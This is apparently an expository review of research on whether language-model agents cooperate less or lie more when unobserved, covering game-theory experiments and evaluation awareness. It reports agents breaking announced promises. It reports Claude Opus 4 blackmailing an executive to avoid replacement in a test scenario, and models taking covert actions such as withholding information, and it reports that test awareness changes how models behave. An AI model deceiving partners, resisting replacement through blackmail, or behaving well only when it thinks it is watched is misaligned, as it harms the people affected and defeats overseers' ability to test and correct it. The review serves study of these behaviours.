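A language model learns from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Researchers can have one play a game by describing the game to it and reading its move from the reply, so they can make a round public or private by changing a sentence in the description. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) did this with five small models in *SODE*. Three were reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, a DeepSeek-R1 model and Olmo-3-7B-Think), which write out their working at length before they answer. The other two, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, were instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests and answer more directly.

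### A sentence that makes a choice private

Each trial was a single prisoner's dilemma against a stranger, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The model saw the stranger's recent moves and a score from −5 to +5, which counted each cooperation as +1 and each defection as −1. In half of the 1,000 trials, the prompt said that future opponents would see the model's choice and that its own score would rise or fall accordingly. In the other half, the prompt said the choice was anonymous and nobody would record it.

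| Difference in cooperation, in percentage points | Reasoning models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Public choice compared with anonymous choice | 11.6 | 3.9 |
| Partner with a high score compared with a low one | 53.2 | 37.2 |

With 500 trials of each kind, chance alone would produce a gap of 3.9 points up to about one time in five, but would almost never produce a gap of 11.6. The reasoning models therefore responded to the notice, though much less than to the partner's record. Among Engelmann and Fischbacher's students in Zurich, the gap between public and private was 37 points.

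The students could earn more by keeping a good score, but the models' game ended after one round, so defecting earned them more in both conditions. The notice mentioned future opponents, and the models may have chosen as if those opponents existed.

Most of the reasoning models' cooperation did not depend on the notice. In a few anonymous trials with no information about the partner, they still cooperated 60 per cent of the time. In private, they sometimes defected more against strangers with a perfect score of 5 than against those with a 4. Jung and colleagues read this as a tendency to exploit highly trustworthy partners once reputation no longer matters.

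The same paper includes repeated games under full anonymity. Five copies of a model played one another in pairs for ten rounds at a time, without knowing whether they had met before. These games do not test private defection, because partners saw each other's moves and could retaliate, and there was no public version of the games for comparison.

### When word gets around

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, gave reputation real consequences. Their agents played a repeated donation game in which no two met more than once, and each had instructions to maximise its own long-run payoff. In one version, only the recipient saw what the donor did and could tell nobody. Defection is then the only equilibrium, and four chat models came fairly close to it:

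| Model | Share of turns in which donors helped |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% |

In the other version, the recipient sent everyone a message about the donor in one of five tones, from approving to harsh. With these messages, cooperation can be an equilibrium if δ is at least c/b, as in an ordinary repeated game. Gossip increased cooperation consistently across eight models, and the groups gradually shut out agents that kept defecting.

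Zhu and colleagues found that reasoning models followed the incentives most closely, withholding help when it could bring no return and giving it when a reputation was worth having. Chat models sometimes helped even when they had nothing to gain. A private defector would change its behaviour between the two versions as the reasoning models did, but so would any agent that competently followed its instructions to pursue its own payoff.

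Newer models seem to need an incentive to cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, and all six always defected when a game lasted one round. The researchers then tried four ways to make cooperation worthwhile: repeating the game with the same partner, changing partners but showing each player's record, letting players hand their choice to a mediator, and letting them sign contracts for payments that depended on their actions. Contracts and mediators worked best. Cooperation was far lower when partners changed than when they stayed the same, even though players could see a new partner's record.

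One possible reason is that language models judge one another too leniently. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) reports that current models tend to be overly forgiving judges of reputation and can fail to prevent exploitation in the long run. Such leniency would protect private defectors even when others see what they do.

### Promises, threats and punishment

Agents that can talk before they act may also say one thing and do another. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, put six models into groups of five for 20 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a shared pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. The group elected a manager, who could spend tokens to punish or reward the others.

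In one experiment, the researchers varied who learned about punishments. Either all agents saw them, only the agent that lost tokens did, or that agent saw its loss but not who had caused it or why. The table compares the share of messages in which an agent promised clearly more or less than it gave.

| Model | Everyone sees punishments | Punishments are anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 2.0% |
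| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Grok 3 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| Qwen Plus | 21.4% | 21.7% |

Seyedin and colleagues describe this as cheating when no one is watching, but the manager saw every contribution in all three conditions. The experiment hid the punisher. An agent that loses tokens without learning why has less reason to connect the loss with its last lie, which could explain the increase in cheating even if the agents didn't believe they were unobserved.

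The increases are also small compared with the variation between experiments. With no manager and no communication, groups of Gemini agents contributed something 96 per cent of the time in one experiment and 55.5 per cent in another. Each setup had at most five trials, and the researchers advise caution about differences of a few points.

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap between words and actions. Twenty agents, all running on GPT-5 mini, built up industry and armies while sharing a limited natural resource. They could announce whom they would attack next turn, and the researchers compared about 18,700 announcements with what the agents then did. They found that 44 per cent of announcements were untrue when the prompt did not mention lying, rising to 65 per cent when it gave permission to lie.

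Most of these agents either threatened an attack and held back, or attacked someone other than the target they had named. Only 0.4 to 2 per cent of all announcements were promises of peace followed by an attack, the behaviour closest to defecting on a partner. Agents may have broken a larger share of their promises of peace, since that percentage includes other kinds of announcement in the total. The researchers also counted every mismatch between announcement and action as a lie, although an agent might have changed its plan after seeing its neighbours' new strength.

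Showing some agents a summary of how truthful each neighbour had been left the overall rate of untrue announcements about the same but made attacks after a promise of peace rarer. Reputation thus seems to have discouraged the most harmful kind of lie, in a game where all announcements were public.

Two further studies did vary the audience, but they measured only what agents said. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026), agents in a debate gave one answer in public and another off the record, with the same information each time. Under social pressure, they often moved towards an influential participant's position in public but not in private. Covas (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, found that agents wrote more formally when told that human researchers were monitoring them, and somewhat less formally when told that an automated system was. Being open about a private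 opinion is very different from taking a partner's points in a cooperation game, and neither study shows whether agents that do one also tend to do the other.

### When the model works it out for itself

Telling a model that nobody is watching may not make it behave as if it were unobserved. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) points out that people who are told this have a new claim to trust or doubt, and may become more candid or more guarded. Its own experiment never mentions an observer. A model might likewise infer from a statement about anonymity that someone wants to know what it does in private.

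Models can often tell a test from ordinary use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked models which ones came from tests. Given one example from a test and one from ordinary use, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the first as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Both did better on records of agents carrying out tasks than on chats.

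A model's behaviour can differ greatly depending on whether it concludes that a situation is real. Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Misalignment*, placed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company, where it could blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. They asked it to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that the situation was a test.

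This comparison doesn't establish that the belief caused the difference. The model reached its own conclusion in each run, and whatever led it to call the situation real may also have made blackmail more likely. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence about cause in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They changed how aware OpenAI's models were of being tested and measured covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information. Raising the models' awareness reduced covert actions, and lowering it increased them.

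The researchers had also trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid such actions, which reduced them from 13 per cent of cases to 0.4 per cent. Some of that improvement may have come from the model recognising tests more often, since awareness of being tested itself affects behaviour.

These models behaved somewhat like List's dealers, but neither experiment was a cooperation game or included a partner who could later reward good conduct. The experiments show that a model's conduct can depend on whether it thinks it is being tested, which also undermines the use of simulation to check an agent in advance.

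This creates a problem for experiments with games. A model given a prisoner's dilemma in a prompt has good reason to think that researchers wrote it and will read the answer. If the model behaves better in tests, its anonymous choices may make it look more honest than it would be in real use. The Zurich students also knew that the experimenters could see them, but the experimenters had no reason to doubt that the students thought the game was real.

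### Wording, roles and familiar games

The notice about anonymity is one of many sentences that can change a model's behaviour. Jung and colleagues also had their models play 30 rounds against the generous and extortionate programs that Hilbe and colleagues had used against students. Qwen cooperated 53 points more with the generous programs than with the extortionate ones. When the researchers added a reminder that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total score, the difference rose to 80 points. This 27-point increase was more than twice the effect of the public notice on the reasoning models' average.

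Assigned roles can have even larger effects. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had three models play a group game in English and Vietnamese. When told to be selfish, the models contributed between 0 and about 2 per cent of the time. When told to be cooperative, they contributed more often, but GPT-4o contributed far more often in English than in Vietnamese. A model that defects after reading the word "anonymous" may similarly be adopting a role that the word suggests.

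The prisoner's dilemma is also a textbook example, and the models' training data probably includes many discussions of it. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, tried to make the game harder to recognise by calling the two moves "green" and "brown" instead of their usual names, but a model could still recognise it from its payoffs.

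The researchers' main finding is about average cooperation. They compared nine models with people who had played the game on large networks, and chose the model whose overall cooperation rate was closest to people's. On a grid of 625 players, its agents cooperated 29 per cent of the time on average, and people 37 per cent. But cooperation varied much more among people, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, compared with 7 among agents. The agents also responded differently to their neighbours. After a defection, for example, the relationship between an agent's cooperation and its neighbours' was the reverse of that among people.

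A change in average cooperation shows little about the rules that individual runs follow. The 11.6-point gap in the reasoning models' choices could reflect a minority of private defectors, if about one in nine runs switched completely from cooperation to defection in private. It could also arise if every run became slightly less likely to cooperate in private.

Huynh and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which rule a player was following from its moves. The training data came from simulated players that always cooperated, always defected, played tit for tat, or repeated their last move after a good result and switched after a bad one. The classifier was correct about 94 per cent of the time when 5 per cent of moves were errors. The researchers then applied it to ten-round games between models released in 2024.

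Knowing which model it faced would have helped a partner only a little. The switching rule was the most common for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5 per cent) and GPT-4o (34.1 per cent), while Mistral Large showed a nearly even mix of all four rules. These figures cover only games that the classifier labelled with more than 90 per cent confidence, and one game could count towards several rules. For example, three of the four rules predict the same moves if both players cooperate throughout.

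The classifier has no category for private defection, and could not have detected it, because both players saw every move.

### Have such agents lost to honest ones?

To show private defection in the strict sense, an experiment would have to give the same agent both public and private rounds in one game, with a reputation that affects its later payoffs. None of these experiments does this. Jung and colleagues varied whether a choice was public, but the choice had no later consequences. Zhu and colleagues included later consequences, but the rounds in each game were either all public or all private.

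None of these studies has private defectors compete with honest cooperators to see which earn more, either. The closest is *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), which simulates a society of language-model agents that hunt together and reproduce. Each agent's prompt gives it a moral type, such as selfish or reciprocal. In one case, where every agent could read the others' types, the cooperative agents kept the selfish ones out of their hunts, and both selfish agents died without offspring. But a private defector depends on looking like an honest agent, which it can't do if others can read its type. The study also has a version with hidden types, which is closer to the problem of reputation, but it doesn't have separate public and private rounds in which selfish agents could act differently.

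Tewolde and colleagues measured competition by having every model play every other and using replicator dynamics to let the more successful ones spread. Cooperation increased under the arrangements that rewarded it, so the models that spread in those settings were on the whole the more cooperative ones. But the competitors were six commercial and open models that differed in many ways, and their records were accurate, whereas a private defector would try to keep its worst acts out of its record.

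The outcome would also depend on how the victims respond. In the 30-round games, Llama cooperated 12 percentage points more with the extortionate programs than with the generous ones. It was also 28 percentage points more likely to cooperate after a partner had exploited it than after both had cooperated. A private defector could exploit a population of agents like Llama even without hiding its defections. Qwen nearly always stopped cooperating after a betrayal, so it would punish any defection it noticed.

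The gossip experiment could test this question if it were changed so that some recipients could always report what a donor did, others could do so only occasionally, and donors knew which kind they faced. The experimenters would need to repeat the test with several wordings. They would also need to avoid telling agents to maximise their own payoff, because an agent that defected in private might then only be following instructions.
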